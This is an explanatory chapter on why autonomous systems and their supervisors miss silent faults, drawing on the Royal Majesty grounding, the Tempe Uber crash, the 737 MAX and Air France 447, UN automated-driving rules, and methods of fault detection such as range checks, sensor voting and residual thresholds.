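# Why autonomous systems and their supervisors miss major faults, and how to design for them

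## How reliance on automation lets a fault go unnoticed

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for long stretches without a person choosing each action. Examples include a ship's autopilot and an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a multi-step task by calling tools such as databases, files and web services. Most such systems have a supervisor, a person whose job is to watch the system and step in when it fails.

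A fault is something wrong in a component, an input or the surroundings that can lead the system to do harm or stop doing its job. A visible fault produces a signal, such as an error message or an alarm. A silent fault produces plausible output and no error signal, so a supervisor can find it only by comparing the output with another source of information. People tend to stop making that comparison once a system has worked well for a long time. The system can have a similar weakness if its designers assumed that a sensor reading would be correct or that a backup would work. Both weaknesses contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995.

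### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the voyage. The three-year-old ship was returning from Bermuda to Boston, about 677 nautical miles, with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot could steer along a programmed track and correct for wind and current, using position data from whichever of two receivers the crew selected. The crew normally selected the satellite receiver (GPS). The officers regarded the other receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land, as a backup.

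The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found nothing wrong. At about 12:30 he compared the positions from the two receivers, which agreed to within about a mile. At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. Its antenna cable ran unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where a crew member could trip over it, and had separated at the antenna. The signal returned for a few minutes shortly after 13:00, then disappeared for the rest of the voyage.

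Without satellite signals, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known point and the distance and direction travelled since. The receiver took these from the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. Its estimates did not account for the sideways push of wind and sea. Asaf Degani reports in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* that the resulting error grew by about half a nautical mile an hour.

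The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and from then on its small screen showed SOL (no valid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning). These letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, according to *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002), a reconstruction of the voyage from the crew's side. The receiver stood on the chart table behind a curtain, away from the console where the officer on watch sat. It also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

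All the watch officers testified that they never saw the letters, though they knew what the letters meant. Every hour the officer on duty read the coordinates off the receiver and plotted them on the paper chart. The chart matched the radar map on the console because both used the same receiver. A second receiver, the Loran-C, was within arm's reach. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart, but Degani estimates that the ship was about 14 miles off its track by then. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

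That evening the ship approached the traffic lanes that lead into Boston past the shoals off Nantucket Island. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target exactly where the map showed the entrance buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles to the west. Glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye, but he didn't think he needed to. After the second officer took over at 20:00, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing further. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

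The depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, its harbour setting. At 22:25 the ship struck a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket and 17 miles from where the officers believed they were. The error had lasted about 33 and a half hours by the logged times, though the NTSB put it at more than 34. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

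### From detection to a safe state

A successful response to a fault has five links:

- **Detect:** a person or a device registers that something is wrong.
- **Identify:** someone works out what has failed and what depends on it.
- **Decide who acts:** responsibility passes to a particular person, to the system itself or to a separate controller.
- **Act:** whoever has responsibility carries out a response in the time left.
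- **Reach a safe state:** the system arrives at a condition that it can hold and in which the remaining risk is acceptable.

On the Royal Majesty, the receiver detected the loss of its signal almost at once, but the information appeared only on a small screen on the chart table. The people on the bridge first noticed something was wrong at 22:20 on the second day, when the ship veered and heeled over. The second officer switched to manual steering. Lützhöft and Dekker infer that he still believed the ship was in the traffic lane and suspected the steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar at a longer range and saw land less than 10 miles away. He checked the chart and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

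The master needed less than five minutes to recognise the danger, take charge and give an order. A day earlier there would have been ample time, and selecting the other receiver might have been enough. Company procedures required an officer to call the master if a navigation mark did not appear on time. When the buoy did not appear, the second officer had instead reported it as seen, so the master, who had the authority to change course, had no reason to do so.

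The ship was still not in a safe state after it stopped. The company planned to take passengers off by ferry but had to cancel because the seas were getting worse, and the ship stayed on the shoal for almost a day until five tugs pulled it free.

### Complacency and automation bias

The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" on automation first among the probable causes. Researchers use two narrower terms, complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, with worse performance as a result. A complacent supervisor therefore fails to gather evidence. Automation bias means discounting evidence the supervisor already has because the machine advises otherwise or gives no alert.

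The hourly plotting is a case of complacency, since the officers read the coordinates but did not check where they came from. The second officer's response to the red lights is closer to automation bias, because he went by the map despite reports from two lookouts that did not fit his supposed position.

Earlier experience had also taught the crew to expect an alarm when the satellite signal was lost. In previous months the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the signal for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump about and usually set off a loud alarm at the console. The owners moved the antenna in February 1995 to reduce these interruptions. On the June voyage the map was steady and no alarm sounded, so the officers probably assumed that the GPS data were good. The NTSB described this as an inversion of primary and backup, because the officers relied on the alarm, which should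 have been the backup, and stopped looking at the receiver's own status display.

Whether the officers were complacent depends on the standard used to judge them. The NTSB applied the rule of seamanship that a navigator should never depend on a single source of position. The company's written instructions were looser, requiring a position check at least every 30 minutes but not specifying a method or mentioning a comparison of the two receivers. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that were available from data that were observable, meaning that a person doing the job would notice them and understand what they implied. Two small letters beside a position were available. So were the Loran-C coordinates, but it is hard to judge the distance between two positions without plotting both. In their view, the investigators cited research on how equipment shapes behaviour but still blamed the crew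 for not trying harder.

The criticism is persuasive about the receiver's display but much less so about the last two hours, when an officer reported seeing a buoy he had not seen. It is also too harsh on the investigators, because the NTSB named deficient equipment design and inadequate training among the probable causes, alongside the officers' conduct.

### Bainbridge's argument about the tasks left to people

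Twelve years before the grounding, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why attentive, competent people might fail in this position. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are monitoring the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

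Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice may keep overshooting and correcting, unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people build and retain it by using it. Operators must also know what the process is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to learn this before taking control, but a supervisor who has to respond suddenly has no time to do so. Takeovers require more skill than ordinary operation because they happen when something is already wrong.

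Bainbridge considered monitoring close to impossible for people, because laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect faults, which leaves the problem of who will notice when an alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. That fairly describes the hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty. When a computer has taken over decisions because it makes them faster and better than a person can, the supervisor cannot check them as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

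STN Atlas, which made the ship's autopilot, warned in its manual that navigators might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development, but that would not answer Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm system is not working properly.

The grounding supports Bainbridge's point about monitoring better than her point about fading skill. The master had been at sea for 32 years, and the NTSB criticised the officers for neglecting practices they knew. But they lacked experience of the equipment failing. None of them had served on a ship with this kind of integrated bridge before. They had learned it on the job, without simulator training, and the second officer had probably seen few malfunctions. Their case fits what Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems,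 which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training that person. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, applies her analysis to office work in which AI agents do the tasks and a human operator monitors them.

### How a system relies on its own inputs and backups

Just as the officers relied on the autopilot, the autopilot relied on the GPS receiver. The receiver, made by Raytheon, labelled its output as GPS data whether the positions came from satellites or from dead reckoning. The industry's data standard had no mode code for dead reckoning, so Raytheon's engineers used a separate status flag to mark the estimated positions as invalid. STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read that flag. Its engineers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields or stop transmitting. The autopilot therefore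 steered by the estimates as though they were satellite positions.

The officers were relying on an alarm in the autopilot to warn them of a position error. The autopilot continuously calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than a set limit, which was 200 metres on this voyage. The check works while the receiver is using satellites, because an error in one position will not normally appear in the other. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log. The difference between them stayed near zero while both moved away from the ship's true position, eventually by 17 nautical miles (about 31 kilometres).

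The receiver's backup mode made the fault harder to notice because it kept supplying believable positions. If the receiver had sent blank fields instead, the autopilot would have switched to its own estimate and highlighted the change on all of its displays. The ship might still have drifted, but the officer at the console would have had a notice of the fault in front of him within an hour or so of leaving port. Bainbridge had described how automatic control in general can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

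Loran-C data reached the autopilot throughout the voyage, but the autopilot was designed to use one receiver at a time and never compared the two receivers' positions. The NTSB concluded that comparing them, and sounding an alarm when they disagreed, might have prevented the accident. It also concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis would probably have exposed these weaknesses. In such an analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences through the whole system. Each manufacturer's assumption was defensible for its own product, but the fault lay in how the two products were connected.

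## Deciding who responds to each fault, and whether they have time

A failure modes and effects analysis lists faults and their consequences. The designer then needs to choose a responder for each fault, which can be the system itself, a person on the spot, a person watching from elsewhere, or an automatic stop. Nobody had made that choice for the loss of the satellite signal on the Royal Majesty, so the response was left to officers who did not know about the fault.

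Once a fault has a responder, the designer can ask whether that responder has enough time. The passage of control from a system to a person is called a takeover. It includes the time the person needs to understand the situation as well as the time to reach the controls. For a fault to end safely, the following has to hold:

time from warning to harm ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to act

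The time to act includes the time the action needs to take effect, such as the seconds a car needs to stop after the driver brakes. When a fault gives no warning, the time to notice starts when the person could first have seen evidence of the fault, and it may be longer than the rest of the response combined. On the Royal Majesty, the time to notice was about 33 hours.

For a self-driving car, the first lines of a responder table might look like this, with rough times:

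| Fault or event | Time before harm | First responder | If the first responder fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | One or two seconds | The system | Nobody |
| A tyre blows out at speed | About a second | The system, which steadies the car | Automatic stop |
| The main power supply fails | A few seconds | Automatic stop, on a separate supply | Nobody |
| Lane markings disappear at roadworks | Ten seconds or more, if the sensors see far enough | The driver, on request | Automatic stop |
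| The planned motorway exit approaches | Minutes | The driver, on request | Automatic stop before the exit |
| Police close the road and nobody is in the driver's seat | Minutes, once the car has stopped | A remote person | The car stays where it is |

The rows that end in "nobody" deserve the most testing, because there is no backup if the first response fails. Writing down the times also shows where the responder is badly chosen. For example, a driver who is reading can't be relied on to respond in time when the car ahead brakes hard, even if the owner's manual tells drivers to stay alert.

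### The time budget in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

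The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

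The car did not brake at that point, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when this second began. If braking within the permitted limits could still prevent the collision when the second ended, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

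The operator looked up from her phone about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

An alert 3.9 seconds before impact would have given the operator 2.6 seconds to look up, see the woman and start braking fully in time to stop. At that point, the car's recorded distance from her was about 74 metres (243 feet) and its recorded speed was 20 metres per second (44.8 mph). The Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 20² ÷ (2 × 9), or about 22 metres. The car would have covered the other 52 metres in 2.6 seconds.

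When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Full braking from 43 mph needed about 21 metres, so the car could have stopped in time only if it had braked instantly. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s², which needed about 27 metres, so the collision was already unavoidable under Uber's rules. The alert did not sound until the car was less than four metres away.

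The NTSB nonetheless found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That finding depends on the operator seeing the woman without the alert, which came far too late to help. *Transport Topics*, quoting an investigator, reported that the operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and that her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five. That glance covered almost the whole period between the first radar detection and the last moment when braking could have worked.

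Uber's procedures told operators to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. This helps operators react faster once they notice a hazard, but it doesn't help them notice it sooner. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which left them even less time to respond. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when braking could only lessen the impact, and it made Volvo's emergency braking available while the car was driving itself.

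### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in driving simulators, by asking a driver to resume control and timing the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). The studies' mean times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device.

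The driver in the Tempe example had 2.6 seconds available. A driver who needed 2.7 seconds would have hit the woman at about 14 mph, and one who needed four would not have braked before impact. Because little more than a second separates a slow collision from one at full speed, the spread of takeover times matters at least as much as the average.

Individual drivers' takeover times vary even more than the means do. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive a simulated car at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when nothing was wrong. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of about 4.6 seconds, with a range from 2 to nearly 26. When they had been reading, the median was about 6.1 seconds and the range was 3 to 21. These drivers were under no pressure, so the slowest might have been quicker in an emergency. But if a designer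 sets the time budget at the median, half of all takeovers will come too late. Even if only 1% of drivers miss the deadline, a fleet that makes 10,000 requests a day will have 100 late takeovers a day.

A quick response is also not necessarily a good one. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds ahead of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking control before their steering settled. The usual measure of response time stops when the driver first touches the controls, so it captures how long drivers take to notice a problem reasonably well but may miss most of the time they need to understand it. Volunteers in a simulator also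 tend to expect something to happen. An operator on an uneventful test route has less reason to, and attention lapses when a system rarely fails.

### Crediting a person with control that the design has removed

A responder table can look complete and still rely on someone who is no longer there. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how this happens when a company adds self-driving equipment to an ordinary car. The car's makers will have followed ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Under it, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and its controllability, meaning whether a competent driver could prevent the harm.

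The ratings together set an integrity level from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. A hazard with the highest severity and exposure gets level B if 99% of drivers could control it, and level D if fewer than 90% could. Engineers who count on the driver can therefore justifiably build a part to a lower level. If another company then removes the driver, a part built to level B should have been built to level D, unless the automation can do whatever the driver would have done.

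Koopman and colleagues list some things drivers do that no one wrote down as requirements. Drivers press much harder on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, hold the car straight after a tyre bursts, find a way to the roadside after debris smashes the windscreen, and steer to a stop by starlight after the lights fail at speed. The company that adds the automation may never see the original analysis, and would then have to guess which of these abilities the car's safety depends on.

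They recommend that the company obtain the assumptions or reconstruct them. Where it cannot, its engineers should analyse how the vehicle's own parts can fail, and assume that any defect reported on comparable production cars could also occur in theirs. Such defects have included uncommanded acceleration, a long lag in braking, and a drivetrain that reported the opposite of the car's direction of travel. Using reported defects is the more useful of these two steps, because it is harder for an engineer to dismiss a failure as too unlikely when owners have already reported it.

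Koopman and his colleagues discuss vehicles that have no driver, but the same mistake is possible when a person is in the driver's seat. Uber counted on the operator at Tempe as the main protection in an emergency, yet its software spent one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash waiting for her to act, without telling her it was waiting. She had a working steering wheel and pedals, but by then there was too little time for her to use them effectively.

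In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, the NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner look at the same crash in terms of who carries the risk. They find two forms of moral hazard, a term from insurance and finance for the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences. In the first, the owner of an autonomous system puts it into use without accepting full responsibility for its failures, which passes the risk to whoever buys or operates it. They think liability rules and other policy can often deal with this. In the second, people near a reliable machine come to feel protected by it and behave less carefully. For this they suggest design changes, such as features that keep people engaged or discourage misplaced trust.

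The paper places the Tempe operator in the group that comes to feel protected. It argues that she had seen the car drive correctly and had gradually handed the job of keeping people safe over to it. It contrasts this with the NTSB's finding of complacency, which it takes to imply that she cared more about a television programme than a stranger's life. That reading is unfair, since complacency describes how much someone checks, not how much they care. The paper, which describes itself as speculative, also offers no evidence that could distinguish the two explanations. Its more practical point is that people are poor at detecting an untrustworthy machine, and that telling them to do so does not give them the ability.

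Uber's own conduct fits the NASA paper's description of an owner passing on risk at least as well. Uber put an unfinished system on a public road with less emergency braking than the unmodified car had, and made one operator responsible for making up for the missing braking.

### How fast Boeing assumed pilots would respond

For the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to a fault. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It used only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor reading was false, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

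The NTSB reviewed Boeing's assessment of this hazard in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column, use the column's switches to correct the stabiliser and, if necessary, cut the power to its motor. Boeing's test pilots tried this in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but the tests did not simulate the sensor failure that caused the movement in the accidents. That failure also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews had to work out which of these mattered while struggling to hold the nose up.

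According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), federal guidance let manufacturers assume that a pilot would respond within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS could move the stabiliser by its full 2.5 degrees in less than ten seconds. If the pilot corrected it, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch.

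Indonesia's transport safety committee, which investigated the Lion Air crash, concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the captain countered it more than 20 times without identifying the cause. The previous day, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing had assumed, but not dependably enough for the aircraft's safety to rely on it, particularly when one failed sensor could both start the emergency and set off misleading alarms.

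### The abrupt handover on Air France 447

The operator at Tempe had almost no time to respond after the alert, but even the crew of Air France flight 447, who had more than four minutes, did not have enough. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night, at an altitude where the controls must be moved gently.

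The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, according to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau (2012). The established procedure was to disregard them and hold a known nose angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the Atlantic about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

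The pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they never worked out why. The flight computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but the cockpit displayed no clear message about this. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. It later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the sensor data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

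This fault had looked acceptable because manufacturers and regulators assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the problem quickly enough to pick the right procedure. The BEA criticised that reasoning. There may be no upper limit on how long a startled crew needs to understand an unfamiliar fault, and a longer warning period alone does not solve that. A handover that tells people what has failed and what to do in the next few seconds shortens the time they need to understand the fault, which is the time the crew of flight 447 ran out of. The system can also keep flying or driving while they work it out.

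### What the rules for automated driving require

A central idea of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, is that the system keeps driving during the handover. These systems steer and control speed on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. They may drive at up to 130 km/h, and any system that goes above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop. The driver may do other things but must be available to take over.

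When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Several times then apply:

- **At 0 seconds:** the system keeps driving and switches off any entertainment on the car's own screens.
- **By 4 seconds:** the warning has to become stronger and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or similar physical signal.
- **From 10 seconds:** if the driver has not responded, the system may begin to bring the car to a standstill. This is the minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

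At 130 km/h a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The system must therefore be able to drive for more than half a kilometre after requesting a takeover. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must send the request early enough to stop the car before the event if the driver does not respond.

Ten seconds would have been enough for the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment but not for the slowest. The regulation's automatic stop covers the slower drivers. The regulation also requires the car to check beforehand that someone is ready to respond. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and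 a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. It must then warn the driver, and issue a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

These checks can establish that a driver is awake and looking at the road, but not that the driver has understood the situation, which was the missing step on flight 447. The ten seconds are also not guaranteed, because the stop may begin immediately after a severe failure of the vehicle or the system. The regulation accepts that the system may then no longer meet all of its requirements. Manufacturers have to declare which failures they class as severe, and an assessor should check that list for faults without a dependable responder.

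The United Nations rules for emergencies are nearly the opposite of Uber's design. If avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 m/s² or more, the system has to respond itself instead of relying on the driver at the last second. It has to respond even when it can only reduce the harm, using the car's full braking power if necessary.

Drivers of cars with less automation have no such protection. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers driver assistance systems, which can steer and control speed while the driver constantly supervises. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to an extension of these rules. It argued that the driver remains fully responsible in law while the car does more and more of the driving. Its automation specialist called the expectation of split-second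 intervention after long periods of monitoring "a recipe for disaster". The objection is sound, given the measured takeover times. Drivers can be relied on to respond within a second or two only while they are attending to the road, and the main safeguard cannot confirm that they are, because it only checks that they are visually engaged.

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026; UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because countries approve vehicles differently. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*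 (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must do this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews.

The new rules specify who responds to a fault. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two classes of driving feature. The first relies on a fallback user, a person who must resume control on request, and the system must verify that this person is ready before it hands over. The second must work without one. If the fallback user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition.

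A remote person can also respond. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises draft guidance, submitted by the United Kingdom in April 2026, on instructions from police and others who direct traffic. Under it, a system with a fallback user could pass control to that user. Manufacturers could also arrange for remote intervention or allow the officer to drive the vehicle.

During the drafting, the working group's Japanese co-chair explained that the new texts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits handovers because the right amount of time for one depends on the vehicle, the road and the fault. It also gives assessors more responsibility, because they have to ask for the time budget behind each handover and the measured spread of response times that supports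 it.

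## How a system can detect its own faults

A system can request a takeover or stop automatically only after something has detected the fault. To find a silent fault, the system has to compare its data with a fixed limit, a second sensor's readings, a prediction, or a model's training examples. Each method misses faults that don't change the result of its comparison.

### Range checks and watchdog timers

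A range check raises an alarm when a reading is outside fixed limits. Engineers can also check a reading's sign or how quickly it changes. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, a NASA paper on spacecraft, recommends at least two sets of limits for each quantity, yellow and red. Designers or mission operators choose the limits from experience or the supplier's advice. They also have to choose which quantities to monitor, because an onboard computer has limited time and memory for checks.

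A watchdog timer detects a program that has stopped running. The program must restart a countdown at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and a separate circuit restarts the computer or switches to a backup.

Range checks miss a wrong value that lies within the limits, and watchdog timers miss a program that runs on time with wrong data. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty would have passed both checks, because it sent plausible positions without interruption. A database tool that promptly gives an AI agent the wrong customer's record would also pass both.

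Limits also depend on what engineers know when they set them. A month after the launch of Cassini, NASA's Saturn probe, its propellant tanks were first pressurized and a regulator leaked badly. Nobody had planned for that kind of failure, and Bajwa reports that engineers had to change how the probe's fault protection applied its limits.

### Comparing sensors with one another

A second sensor can expose a wrong reading that a range check would accept. If two altimeters differ by 500 metres, at least one is wrong, but the system can't tell which from the difference alone. With three altimeters, the system can use the middle reading, or the one that two of them agree on, and keep working.

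Suppose each of three sensors has a 0.001 probability of failing in any hour, and the vote goes wrong when two fail. If the failures are independent, a particular pair fails in the same hour with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. There are three pairs, so the vote goes wrong with a probability of about 0.000003 per hour, or roughly once in 333,000 hours. A single sensor would fail about once in 1,000 hours.

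That figure assumes that someone replaces a failed sensor within the hour. If the failed sensor stays in service for 100 hours, the chance that one of the other two also fails in that time is about 18%. A voting system therefore needs to report the first failure even though its output is still correct.

The calculation also leaves out common-cause failure, in which one event, such as icing, a power cut or a mistake in shared software, disables several components or systems at once. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from events that disable all three, the probability of a failed vote rises by 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005 an hour. This increase is about 17 times the probability of two independent failures. With common-cause failures included, three sensors are still about 19 times more dependable than one, compared with more than 300 times in the first calculation.

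Adding a fourth identical sensor would reduce only the smaller of the two probabilities. To reduce the common-cause probability to 0.000003, engineers would have to cut the share of failures that have a common cause from 5% to 0.3%. The 5% is an illustration, and the true share is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. An assessor who sees a very small failure probability for a redundant system should ask what share the designers assumed, and why.

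A common cause can also make the sensors agree on a wrong value, so comparing them produces no alarm, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

Engineers can reduce the share of failures that have a common cause by using sensors that work on different physical principles. Bajwa recommends a similar approach for small spacecraft that cannot carry spares, where a different component may be able to take over from a failed one. The much larger Cassini had four reaction wheels to turn it, three power generators and two main engines. Its designers also listed the parts whose failure could end the mission, such as the propellant tanks, and accepted the risk because large design margins made failure unlikely. An assessor can use such a list to see which parts the design relies on not to fail.

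### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

Software can also predict what a sensor should read. A lander's computer, for example, can estimate its altitude from the last known altitude and its speed since then, and compare the estimate with the altimeter. Engineers call the difference the residual:

residual = |measured value − predicted value|

The system raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between a measurement and its predicted value, exceeds a threshold. This can catch a reading that would be normal at another time, such as an altitude of 5 kilometres just before touchdown. It misses errors smaller than the threshold and errors that affect the measurement and the prediction equally. Slow drift is especially hard to detect because many systems correct the prediction with each new measurement, so the prediction drifts along with the measurement.

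Healthy sensors are noisy, so any useful threshold will produce some false alarms. Suppose that a system checks itself once an hour and has one fault per 10,000 hours. The check detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without one. In 10,000 hours it will produce about 0.99 real alarms and ten false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

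About ten in every eleven alarms are false, even though both error rates look low, because faults are rare. For every hour that contains a fault, 9,999 hours do not, and each of those could produce a false alarm. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are false, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would reduce that share to about half.

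The usual way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold, which makes the check miss more faults. The table below keeps the same fault rate and assumes normally distributed noise. It gives thresholds in standard deviations, which measure how much healthy readings vary. A large fault shifts the reading by 5.6 standard deviations and a small one by 2.8. The last column assumes that all faults are large.

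| Threshold | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Large faults detected | Small faults detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | About 215 | Over 99.9% | 69% | 0.5% |
| 3.3 | About 10 | 99% | 31% | 9% |
| 4.3 | About 0.2 | 90% | 7% | 84% |

At the highest threshold most alarms are real, but the check misses one large fault in ten and almost all small ones. The best threshold depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If the car only slows gently, a false alarm does little harm, so the threshold can be low. If the car brakes hard on a busy road instead, a false alarm is dangerous, which is why Uber's engineers programmed the car that crashed at Tempe to delay braking.

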